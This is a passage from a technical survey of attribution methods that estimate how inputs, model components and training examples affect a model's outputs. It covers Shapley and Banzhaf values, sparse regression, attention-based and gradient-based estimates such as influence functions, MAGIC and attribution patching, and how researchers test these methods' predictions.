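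In the toy case, both values give a, b and c a score of 1 each. The two values differ when more than two elements are redundant. The table shows each duplicate's score when any one of them is enough to add 2.

| Score | 2 duplicates | 3 duplicates | 10 duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Shapley | 1 | 0.67 | 0.2 |

The Shapley values always sum to 2, so they correctly predict the result of removing all ten duplicates. They are wrong about smaller removals. For example, they predict a drop of 1 when five of the ten are removed, but the output does not change. The ten Banzhaf values predict almost no drop in either case.

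Researchers have applied these values to all three kinds of element. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values for input features by running LIME with the weights given above. Ghorbani and Zou developed Data Shapley for training examples in 2019 and Neuron Shapley for neurons a year later. Data Shapley usually explains a model's accuracy on a whole test set, while datamodels explain the model's margin on one image.

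Wang and Jia (2022) argue in *Data Banzhaf* that the Banzhaf value suits training data better because it is less sensitive to chance in training. They scored 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values, so the rankings were close to random. Neither score clearly separated the mislabelled images from the others.

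The weights help explain why. With 20 elements, the Shapley value places 1/20 of an element's total weight on the single subset containing all the others, so chance variation in that one measurement has a large effect on the score. The Banzhaf value places only 1/524,288 of the weight there and averages over many more measurements. Wang and Jia define the safety margin as the largest error in the outputs that cannot reverse the order of any two clearly distinguishable examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin among semivalues, a class of weighted averages of marginal contributions that also includes Shapley values and leave-one-out effects.

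The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. The estimate for each element can use every trained model, by subtracting the average output of the models trained without the element from the average output of those trained with it. Wang and Jia show that no other semivalue can reuse all the measurements as efficiently.

That result is about stability, but a stable score can still measure the wrong effect. Almost all subsets of a 50,000-example dataset contain between 24,500 and 25,500 examples. Banzhaf values therefore describe an example's effect on a model trained with about half the data. Someone deciding whether to delete ten examples from the full dataset needs to know their effect on a model trained with nearly all of it.

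Shapley values are instead justified as the only scores that satisfy four rules, one of which requires the scores to sum to the total output. Wang and Jia report the argument that this rule is unnecessary in machine learning, because many applications use only the ranking of the examples. The rule matters when dividing a payment among data providers, but for prediction it guarantees accuracy only on the full and empty sets.

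Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared KernelSHAP with ContextCite's uniform weighting on language-model prompts. Removing the sentences that ContextCite scored highest lowered the probability of the original response more than removing those that KernelSHAP scored highest, especially when both methods had few ablations to learn from. This supports uniform weighting for finding influential sentences from few ablations, but does not test how well either method predicts the results of other ablations.

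### Using fewer ablations per explanation

Sparsity is the simplest way to reduce the number of ablations needed. If only k of N sentences affect a response, a theorem from statistics implies that a number of ablations proportional to k × log(N) is enough for LASSO. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this to explain why ContextCite needs so few. For a response that depends on two sentences, doubling the length of the article increases the number of ablations needed only slightly, while doubling the number of influential sentences doubles it. The theorem does not give the constant, so the figure of 32 ablations comes from experiments.

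Experiments on text support the sparsity assumption. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and found that, even in long articles, often only a few removals changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more. They also reuse the same 32 ablations for every statement in a response, so explaining a second statement takes little extra computation.

Sparse regression has worked for attribution to both training data and inputs. COAR uses no sparsity penalty, so it needs more ablations than there are components. However, Shah and colleagues found that using two to five times fewer ablations reduced accuracy only slightly. Sparsity may suit a network's components less well than an article's sentences, if many components contribute a little to each output.

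### Learning to predict scores across cases

A sparse regression still has to start again for each new prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this with AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. AT2 learns how to turn a language model's attention weights into attribution scores. These weights are available whenever the model generates text, but averaging them over all heads works well for some models and badly for others. AT2 therefore learns one coefficient for each head:

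score of source i = the sum over heads h of θₕ × (the attention that head h pays to source i)

A source can be a token or a sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients θₕ by running 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 forward passes in total, and choosing the values whose scores best predicted the results. Scoring a new response then requires no ablations and takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Compared with running 32 ablations per response, this method saves computation overall after about 2,000 responses.

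AT2 performed about as well as separate regressions that used many ablations for each response. Coefficients learned on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself, and coefficients learned on tokens also worked for sentences. The tests covered both supplied articles and the reasoning a model wrote before its answer.

During training, AT2 ablates a token by blocking the model's attention to it, whereas ContextCite deletes the text, so their scores predict the effects of different kinds of removal. AT2 learns its scores by maximising the correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Multiplying all the coefficients by ten would not change that correlation, so the scores can predict which ablation will have a larger effect but not how large it will be.

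Both of AT2's tests concern input attribution. The method would need changes to work for training data, because a model's attention weights apply to the text in its input, not to the examples it was trained on.

*Stochastic Amortization* uses a more general approach that covers two kinds of element. Covert and colleagues train a neural network to take an image, or another piece of data, and predict its attribution scores directly. They show that the network can learn from rough estimates of the scores if those estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average, so researchers can avoid computing accurate scores to train it.

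In the toy case, for example, one random measurement of a's marginal contribution gives 2 if b is absent and 0 if b is present. Neither is the Shapley value of 1. But a prediction that minimises the squared error over many such measurements will be their average, which is 1. The network can combine rough estimates from many similar cases in the same way, without a precise estimate for any of them. For unbiased estimates:

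error against the rough estimates = error against the true scores + variance of the rough estimates

The variance of the estimates does not depend on the network's predictions, so training on rough but unbiased estimates has the same best solution as training on true scores. High variance only slows learning. Bias is more harmful, because the network learns the wrong scores no matter how much data it has.

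Covert and colleagues applied the method to Shapley values, Banzhaf values and LIME scores for input features, and to Data Shapley and datamodels for training data. It was often about ten times faster than existing methods. For data valuation, it was more efficient than scoring each example separately when there were more than about 1,000 examples to learn from. It is therefore most useful for scoring a whole dataset and offers little for explaining a single prediction.

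One can also calculate scores from predicted outputs of ablations that nobody has run. *DUPRE* (2025) does this for training data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with eight data owners, Banzhaf values computed from its best predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact values, compared with 0.92 for a version that described each subset only by a list of ones and zeros. Eight owners have just 256 possible subsets, so the result is weak evidence about datasets with thousands of separate elements.

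### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

For training data, researchers can also reduce the compute each ablation takes by training a smaller model. This works only if changes to the data affect small and large models similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models of several sizes on ten datasets. They checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave a low loss to the largest model, which had 760 million parameters.

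A model with 57 million parameters generally tracked the large one closely, with 175 times less training compute. Small models could be informative even on tasks where they did no better than random guessing, because their losses still responded to the data similarly to the large model's. The smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, were less reliable. Their losses correlated well with the large model's on four of six test sets, but less well on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

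These experiments compared whole datasets. Khaddaj and colleagues tested scores for individual training examples on image networks. They measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over models retrained on random subsets of the training data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, scores computed from the largest network had an LDS of 0.21. Scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller still reached at least 0.19 when predicting the largest network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the scores became much less accurate only when they came from networks more than 1,000 times smaller.

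On ImageNet, a small network predicts almost as well as a large one, but neither predicts very well. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low LDS to weaknesses in current methods and randomness in training, and say that better methods might change the trade-off between model size and accuracy. They computed the scores with TRAK, which uses gradients, rather than by regression on ablations. The experiment therefore supports using small models for data attribution, but does not directly test using them to generate ablation records with less compute.

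Khaddaj and colleagues studied only training data, where the idea applies most naturally because small and large models can be trained on the same examples. Both models can also read the same prompt, but the small one may rely on different sentences, and running the large one a few dozen times is already practical. A filter or attention head in a small network generally has no counterpart in a large one, so there is no obvious way to transfer a component's score.

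## When can gradients replace ablation experiments?

Datamodels, COAR and ContextCite all learn scores from ablations, which becomes impractical when there are too many elements or each ablation takes too much computation. In an example of component attribution from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the language model Chinchilla 70B computes 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and ablating them one at a time would take a forward pass for each. Gradients can estimate the effects of all these ablations at once. A single backward pass, which usually takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, finds how much a tiny change in each activation would change the output.

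### One estimate for all three kinds

To use a gradient, we have to allow elements to be partly present. Let pᵢ be the presence of element i, from 0 when it is absent to 1 when it is fully present. If f is close to a straight line between those two values, its slope at full presence tells us how far the output falls when we remove the element:

f(all) − f(all except i) ≈ ∂f/∂pᵢ, with every element fully present

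This slope is the first-order estimate of the element's score. Like the scores fitted to ablations, these estimates form an additive surrogate.

Models usually take values, not presences. If the removal rule replaces a value xᵢ with xᵢ′, then a presence of pᵢ means a value of xᵢ′ + pᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), and the chain rule gives:

score of i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Three well-known methods use this formula with different values.

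| Method | What changes | Value when present | Value when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | An input value | Its actual value | 0 |
| Attribution patching | A component's activation | Its value on the prompt | Its value on a contrasting prompt |
| Influence function | The weight on a training example's loss | 1 | 0 |

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching, the kind of ablation that swaps in an activation from another prompt. For each pair of prompts, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

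### Saturation and integrated gradients

The toy case from the first section becomes a smooth function if a, b and c can take any value from 0 to 1:

f = 2(a + b − ab) + c

This formula gives the right output for all eight subsets. Its slopes are 2(1 − b) for a, 2(1 − a) for b, and 1 for c. When a, b and c are all fully present, the slopes are 0, 0 and 1, which equal the leave-one-out effects. The gradient therefore correctly predicts the effect of removing a or b alone, but it predicts no change when both are removed, while the output actually drops by 2.

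A gradient can also be wrong about the effect of a single removal. If f = 2x − x², the slope at x = 1 is 0, but removing x by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The output has saturated, meaning it rose as x increased from 0 but levelled off near x = 1.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids relying on the slope at one point. It averages the slope along the straight path from a baseline, where every input has its "removed" value, to the actual input:

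score of i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that this method satisfies completeness, meaning its scores sum to the difference in output between the actual input and the baseline. For 2x − x², the slope falls steadily from 2 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so it averages 1, which is the correct effect of removing x.

In the toy case, the path sets a, b and c to the same value t and raises t from 0 to 1. The slope for a is 2(1 − t), which averages 1 over the path, and a, b and c each score 1. These scores match the least-squares scores from the previous section. They are wrong about removing a or b alone because averaging corrects for saturation in a single element but not for redundancy between elements.

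In the toy case, these scores are also the Shapley values. The slope at presence t equals the score that least squares would give if the ablations kept each element with probability t, and averaging over all t gives the Shapley value. This match depends on the formula for f and can fail for a neural network, whose output for a half-faded photo need not equal its average output over photos with half of the pixels removed. For a network, integrated gradients guarantees that the scores add up to the effect of removing every element, but not that they predict the effect of removing only some.

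### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, estimates how much each training step on an example lowered the loss on a test example. The estimate is the learning rate (the size of the step) times the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients at that point in training. A training example's score is the sum of these estimates over all the steps that used it.

Zhang and colleagues group TracIn with integrated gradients because both add up small changes along a path. But integrated gradients varies the degree to which elements are present, while TracIn follows a single training run in which every example is present. TracIn does not calculate how the later training steps would have differed without an example.

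A model with one parameter, θ, shows why this matters. Let the test loss and the loss on each of two identical training examples, a and b, be (1 − θ)²/2. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes one step on a and then one on b, with a learning rate of 0.5. The parameter moves to 0.5 and then 0.75, and the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then 0.031.

TracIn gives example a a score of 0.5 and example b a score of 0.125, but removing either one would make training end at θ = 0.5 and raise the final loss by the same 0.094. Example a gets four times the credit only because it came first, when the model had more to learn. Giving duplicates different scores is an error here for predicting removals, though Zhang and colleagues count the ability to do so as an advantage of TracIn.

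### Why influence functions are harder to compute

An input or activation affects the output through one forward pass, so one backward pass is enough to compute the output's gradient with respect to it. The weight of a training example, however, affects the output through all of training, because each update changes the parameters that later updates start from.

Statisticians found a way around this for models such as linear regression, whose training loss is convex (shaped like a bowl) and has a single lowest point. Training always ends at that point, so the route does not matter. One only has to calculate how the lowest point moves when an example's weight changes:

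∂f/∂wᵢ = −(gradient of f)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of example i's loss)

Both gradients are with respect to the final parameters, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for the curvature of the loss, since the minimum moves further in directions where the loss curves less.

Koh and Liang brought this formula to modern machine learning in 2017. Neural networks do not meet its assumptions, because their losses are not convex and training often stops before reaching a minimum. The Hessian is also enormous, with 10^14 entries for a network of 10 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

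Later methods made the calculation more practical. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian with much smaller matrices for each layer, and Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. TRAK, also from 2023, compresses each example's gradient by projecting it onto random directions.

These methods scaled well but often predicted the results of retraining poorly. Bae and colleagues proposed a reason in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They found that the usual estimates can instead approximate how the model would change if training continued from its current parameters, with the example down-weighted and a penalty for moving far from the original model. An estimate may be accurate for this continued training and still not predict the result of retraining from scratch.

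### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom returned to the original derivative and computed it exactly. Their method, MAGIC, approximates the output for any list of example weights w with a first-order Taylor expansion around the full dataset, where every weight is 1:

f̂(w) = f(1, …, 1) + the sum of (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ over all examples

Removing an example sets its weight to 0, so the predicted drop from removing a group of examples is the sum of their derivatives. The same derivatives therefore give predictions for every possible removal.

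The derivatives form a metagradient, a gradient taken through the entire training run. MAGIC computes it with REPLAY, an algorithm that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues published earlier in 2025. It treats training as a chain of states, each containing the parameters and any running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and works backwards through them:

1. Compute how a small change in the final state would affect the output.
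2. Reload the state and the batch of examples from the last update.
3. Compute how each example's weight in that batch affected the state that followed, and from this its effect on the output.
4. Compute how a small change in the reloaded state would affect the output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier update, then add up each example's effects.

In the two-step example, the final test loss has a slope of −0.25 with respect to the final θ. Raising the weight of b moves the final θ at a rate of 0.25, so the derivative of the loss with respect to b's weight is −0.0625. The update on b halves any earlier change in θ, so the slope with respect to θ just after the update on a is −0.125. Raising the weight of a moves θ at that point at a rate of 0.5, so the derivative with respect to a's weight is also −0.0625.

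The identical examples now get identical scores. TracIn did not account for the second step making up much of the progress lost by removing the first. But the metagradient is still a linear estimate. It predicts that the loss rises by 0.0625 if either example is removed and by 0.125 if both are, while the actual rises are 0.094 and 0.469. The errors are large because each removal takes away half or all of the data.

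Storing every state of a long training run would take too much memory, so REPLAY saves only some of them. It reconstructs the others by rerunning updates from the nearest earlier checkpoint, as *GUILD* (2026) explains in an application to robot training data. For T updates, the number of states in memory grows only with log(T), but REPLAY needs about T × log(T) extra training steps. In practice, computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

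MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the example weights causes only a small change in the gradient. Doubling a tiny increase in one example's weight then roughly doubles the effect on the output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense.

Researchers can often find a smooth variant of a training procedure, though Ilyas and Engstrom say this can take work. It is simpler to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

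Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same starting parameters and data order. For a ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions also had the right scale, while the other methods' were off by at least a factor of ten.

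The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods because the tests use the single-model setting, while methods such as TRAK were designed to predict the average over many training runs. Some of their error may come from this mismatch.

The linear estimate becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because the output curves away from it. In a later experiment, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) measured an LDS of 0.91 for MAGIC after removing 1% of CIFAR-10, and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both fractions. The output probably stayed closer to linear there because the fine-tuning took only 256 updates at a very low learning rate, whereas the CIFAR-10 model was trained from scratch for 2,000 updates.

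Other researchers have adapted the test to longer training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which studies how models acquire capabilities, checks its scores by resuming from a stored training state and keeping the data in the same order. Retraining this way measures the quantity that the scores predict.

### Estimating scores for many predictions

MAGIC's main practical weakness is that it needs a separate replay, or backward run through training, for each prediction it explains. Explaining one CIFAR-10 prediction with MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on a single A100, and TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower. But their total computation hardly grows with the number of predictions, so they need less than MAGIC when there are many predictions to explain.

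Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays by explaining mixtures of predictions. Differentiation is linear, so a replay for the sum of two losses returns the sum of their scores. Suppose the true scores of three training examples are (1, 0, 2) for one test image and (0, 1, 2) for another. One replay for both images together returns (1, 1, 4). If we estimate each image's scores as a multiple of this list, the closest estimate for both is (0.5, 0.5, 2). This is exact for the third example, which has the same score for both images, but it gives the first two examples 0.5 each when their true scores are 1 and 0 for one image and 0 and 1 for the other.

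With more replays, the method estimates each image's scores as the closest combination of all the lists measured so far. Finding that combination requires one extra pass per replay that carries derivatives forward through training.

Chen and colleagues offer two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE (Metagradient Approximation by Gram Eigendirections) uses the gradient of each test loss with respect to the final parameters, which is easy to compute. It picks the mixtures that capture the most of these gradients, to minimise the total squared error in the scores. SPELL (Spherical Estimation for the Linear datamodeling score at Low budgets) starts with MAGE's choices, then rescales the test examples so that those with small scores count as much as those with large ones.

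The table shows results for 500 test examples. The error column gives the overall error in the scores relative to their size, and the LDS columns are for removing 1% of the training data.

| Method | Replays | Error in scores, CIFAR-10 | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test example per replay | 50 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
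| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 by definition | 0.91 | 0.995 |

MAGE has the smallest error in the scores yet predicts retraining less well than SPELL, because the scores vary greatly in size. In a larger CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 images, the quarter of images with the largest scores accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size. MAGE can therefore have a low total error even if its scores for the other images are inaccurate. With 500 replays, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on the quarter with the largest scores and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest, compared with 0.76 and 0.59 for SPELL.

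Those images are predictable despite the low figure, since MAGIC reached 0.88 on the same quarter. A researcher can also spot the imbalance in advance, because ranking CIFAR-10 test examples by the size of their loss gradients gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size of their scores (a correlation of 0.999).

Using a tenth of the replays still loses most of MAGIC's accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared their methods with other ways of choosing mixtures, but not with TRAK or EK-FAC. SPELL scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10, not far above the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported for the best older method, although the experiments are not directly comparable. Separate replays remain the better choice for a few important predictions.

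### Correcting attribution patching

Gradients through a single forward pass are easy to compute exactly, so the errors in attribution patching come from the linear approximation. Kramár and colleagues looked for components that have a large effect under activation patching but a low score under attribution patching. These false negatives do more harm than false positives, because researchers can check a short list of high-scoring components by patching each one, but will not check those that scored near zero.

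Saturated attention is one reason gradients can mispredict the effect of an ablation. An attention head compares a vector called a query with others called keys, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. If one weight is already close to 1, a small change in the query hardly affects it, but replacing the query altogether might move the head's attention to another word. Kramár and colleagues calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

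Gradients can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct one in the estimate.

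Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the most important components. Even without the corrections, attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, which included estimating effects from random ablations with a difference in means. The corrections improved it further, though GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts. Gradients can therefore replace most ablations in a search for important components, with activation patching used to verify the components found.

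Researchers can still use random ablations to check AtP\*'s results. Patching random subsets of the components it ranked low puts a statistical limit on how large an effect it might have missed.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term to the estimate. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H is the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation, then:

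estimated change = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For f = 2x − x² at x = 1, removing x sets it to 0, so δ = −1. The gradient term is 0 and the second-order term is ½ × (−2) = −1, which is the correct change. An extra backward pass computes the second-order term without constructing the full Hessian. This fills one of the gaps in the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who suggested using the Hessian for model components.

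A single correction can overshoot when the change in activation is large, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into five smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task uses prompts like the one about Mary and John.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients |
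|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow to run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too slow to run |

The correction works well on the name task for most models, but errors on factual recall remain large even with five steps. In those cases, gradients cannot replace ablation if the exact size of an effect matters.

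Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to a change, not to the component's own activation function. Correcting only for the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%. They therefore argue that local fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete, though they leave AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works at a different level of detail. Relevance patching instead changes the rules of the backward pass throughout the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that it multiplies the same change in activation by this modified gradient.

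The second-order term covers each component separately. In the toy case it adds nothing for a or b, since the output is linear in each. The drop of 2 when both are removed comes from the product ab. To capture such products for every pair, the number of calculations would grow with the square of the number of components.

Researchers can also use a few ablations to correct the gradient estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of neurons, takes the median error and adds it to the estimates for the unmeasured neurons. It uses the remaining measurements to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 measurements for each layer of up to 14,336 neurons, this lowered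 the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

Both strategies found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain is mainly in accuracy for the other neurons. Reusing corrections on new prompts was riskier. For attention heads, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the name task for one model.

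Good results on language models may not extend to other networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For one of these models, π0.5, the two methods' effect estimates had a correlation of 0.089, which was not statistically significant. For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, while activation patching gave a negative one.

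### Which corrections carry over?

The three kinds of attribution share a formula, but their main sources of error have differed. For inputs and components, the gradient was always exact, and the error came from curvature. Most methods for training data did not compute the correct gradient, and MAGIC's results suggest that this was a larger problem than curvature, at least for small removals. Each example usually contributes a tiny part of the training loss, so removing it changes training only slightly, whereas patching an attention head can replace a large part of what later layers receive.

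Curvature also matters for training data when larger amounts are removed. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) adapts integrated gradients to address this. The method starts from a baseline dataset with the same inputs but with labels altered so that the model no longer predicts the test example well. It then moves the labels gradually back to their true values and sums each example's influence along the way. The ordinary influence function is the special case with a single step and a particular choice of baseline.

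Yang and colleagues are motivated partly by the case of a training point that the model fits perfectly. Removing this point leaves the model unchanged, so its influence is zero even on a nearby test point. They call this counterintuitive because neighbouring points jointly support the prediction. But as in the toy case, zero is the correct forecast of the effect of removing that point alone. The path method instead gives the point a share of the credit for a joint effect.

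The evidence for the method comes from small experiments. In linear regression with noisy training data and a nearly noise-free test set, it had an LDS of 0.77, against 0.42 for influence functions, but the two were almost equal when the training data had little noise. On 5,000 MNIST digits, all four methods tested were poor predictors, with an LDS of 0.16 for this method, 0.14 for TracIn, 0.11 for TRAK and 0.10 for influence functions.

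To save computation, Yang and colleagues did not retrain fully at each point on the path. They started from the trained model and updated it for one pass through the data per step, which may partly explain the low scores. An exact version would take far more computation than integrated gradients does for inputs. Averaging over ten points takes ten forward and backward passes for an input, but for a training set it would take ten training runs, plus ten replays for each prediction.

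## How are the predictions tested?

Researchers test attribution scores by running new ablations and comparing the outputs with the predictions. The correlations and LDS values in earlier sections all came from such tests. The result depends on which ablations researchers choose and how they measure agreement, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose researchers draw M random subsets of the elements, S₁ to S_M, and record the output when only those elements remain. The simplest measure of accuracy is a correlation:

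r = correlation of g(Sⱼ) with f(Sⱼ), over j = 1, …, M

Shah and colleagues use the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculate it for each image separately and average the results. LDS uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the outputs:

LDS = rank correlation of (the sum of wᵢ over i in Sⱼ) with f(Sⱼ), averaged over test examples

The constant w₀ is unnecessary because adding it to every prediction doesn't change their order. For training data, f(Sⱼ) is often an average over several retrained models.

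R² also takes account of scale:

R² = 1 − [sum of (f(Sⱼ) − g(Sⱼ))²] / [sum of (f(Sⱼ) − average output)²]

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Guessing the average output every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value. Work on interactions, including the ProxySPEX method, often calls R² "faithfulness", a word with a different meaning in research on circuits.

Researchers can also remove the elements with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls:

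top-k drop = f(all) − f(all except the k highest-scoring elements)

The table shows these measures for the toy case, with the correlations and R² computed over all eight subsets. The constant for the leave-one-out scores is set so that the prediction for the full set is correct.

| Scores of a, b, c | Constant | Correlation | Rank correlation | R² | Top-2 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 | 1 |
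| Fitted: 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1 or 2 (tied scores) |
| Fitted, then doubled: 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −2.25 | 1 or 2 (tied scores) |

The leave-one-out scores predict six of the eight outputs exactly. They are off by 2 on the two subsets that contain neither a nor b, which brings R² down to 0. The fitted scores are off by 0.5 on every subset but do better on all three measures of agreement. Doubling the fitted scores makes most predictions much worse but doesn't change either correlation.

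Removing a and b lowers the output by 2, more than removing any other pair. If we chose by leave-one-out scores, we would remove c and one of the others, which lowers the output by only 1.

### Tests of COAR and ContextCite

COAR's correlation was 0.65 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out was the best of four alternatives that Shah and colleagues tested. Two of the others adapted integrated gradients to components and had low correlations on all three networks in the study.

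COAR's lead is large, but its predictions are still far from exact. R² can't exceed the square of the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.65 the scores explain at most about 42% of the variation in the output, compared with about 12% for leave-one-out.

On CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues fitted the scores with 10% of components ablated and then tested them on larger ablations. The correlation fell from 0.74 at 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. The scores therefore remained useful for ablations slightly larger than those used to fit them.

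Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with both LDS and the top-k drop. For the top-k drop, they measured how much the log-probability of the original response fell, and for LDS, they deleted random sets of sentences. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. The baselines included leave-one-out scores, average attention weights and the size of the gradient for each sentence. They concluded that ContextCite effectively identifies the sentences responsible for a response.

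For k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out on the top-k drop, because a leave-one-out score is the drop from removing one sentence. This advantage can disappear at k = 2, as it does in the toy case.

Shah and colleagues also used COAR's scores to edit models. For each component, they compared its average score on target images with its average on reference images, and divided the difference by its standard error. They then zeroed the components with the most extreme values.

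| Aim of the edit | Components zeroed | Accuracy on the target images |
|---|---|---|
| Make a network forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% → 20% |
| Help the worst-served group in a dataset of bird photos | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% |
| Help the worst-served group in a dataset of faces | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% |
| Disable a planted trigger that makes a network answer "airplane" | 25 of 2,306 | 37% → 84% |

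Most of these edits had little effect on other images, though the edit to the face classifier lowered its overall test accuracy by 5%. This is good evidence that the scores identify components with specific effects. It doesn't show that the scores predict the size of those effects, because the researchers only needed to know which components to remove.

### What random ablations leave untested

Random ablations rarely include the removals that people care about. Correcting the ballpoint-pen error from the first section required zeroing three particular filters. A random ablation of 5% of the network includes all three about once in 8,000 tries, and when it does, it also zeroes 1,133 others. A surrogate could be badly wrong about those three filters and still have a high average correlation. Similarly, a random half of the training data excludes all ten examples in a group of near-duplicates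 about once in 1,000 tries.

A test that uses the same removal rule as the method also can't show whether that rule was a good choice. In the rent example from the second section, the lift scores 100 if we replace it with "no lift" and 10 under the conditional rule. Each score perfectly predicts the effect of its own kind of removal, so both pass their tests. To choose between them, we must decide which kind of removal matters for our purpose.

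LDS has a further limitation when a surrogate includes interactions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds, outputting 1, only if its data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the predicted output for any pair of groups is 1/2, but the model succeeds on four of the six pairs and fails on two. If the test uses only pairs, LDS is undefined because every prediction is the same, even though the Shapley values are exact.

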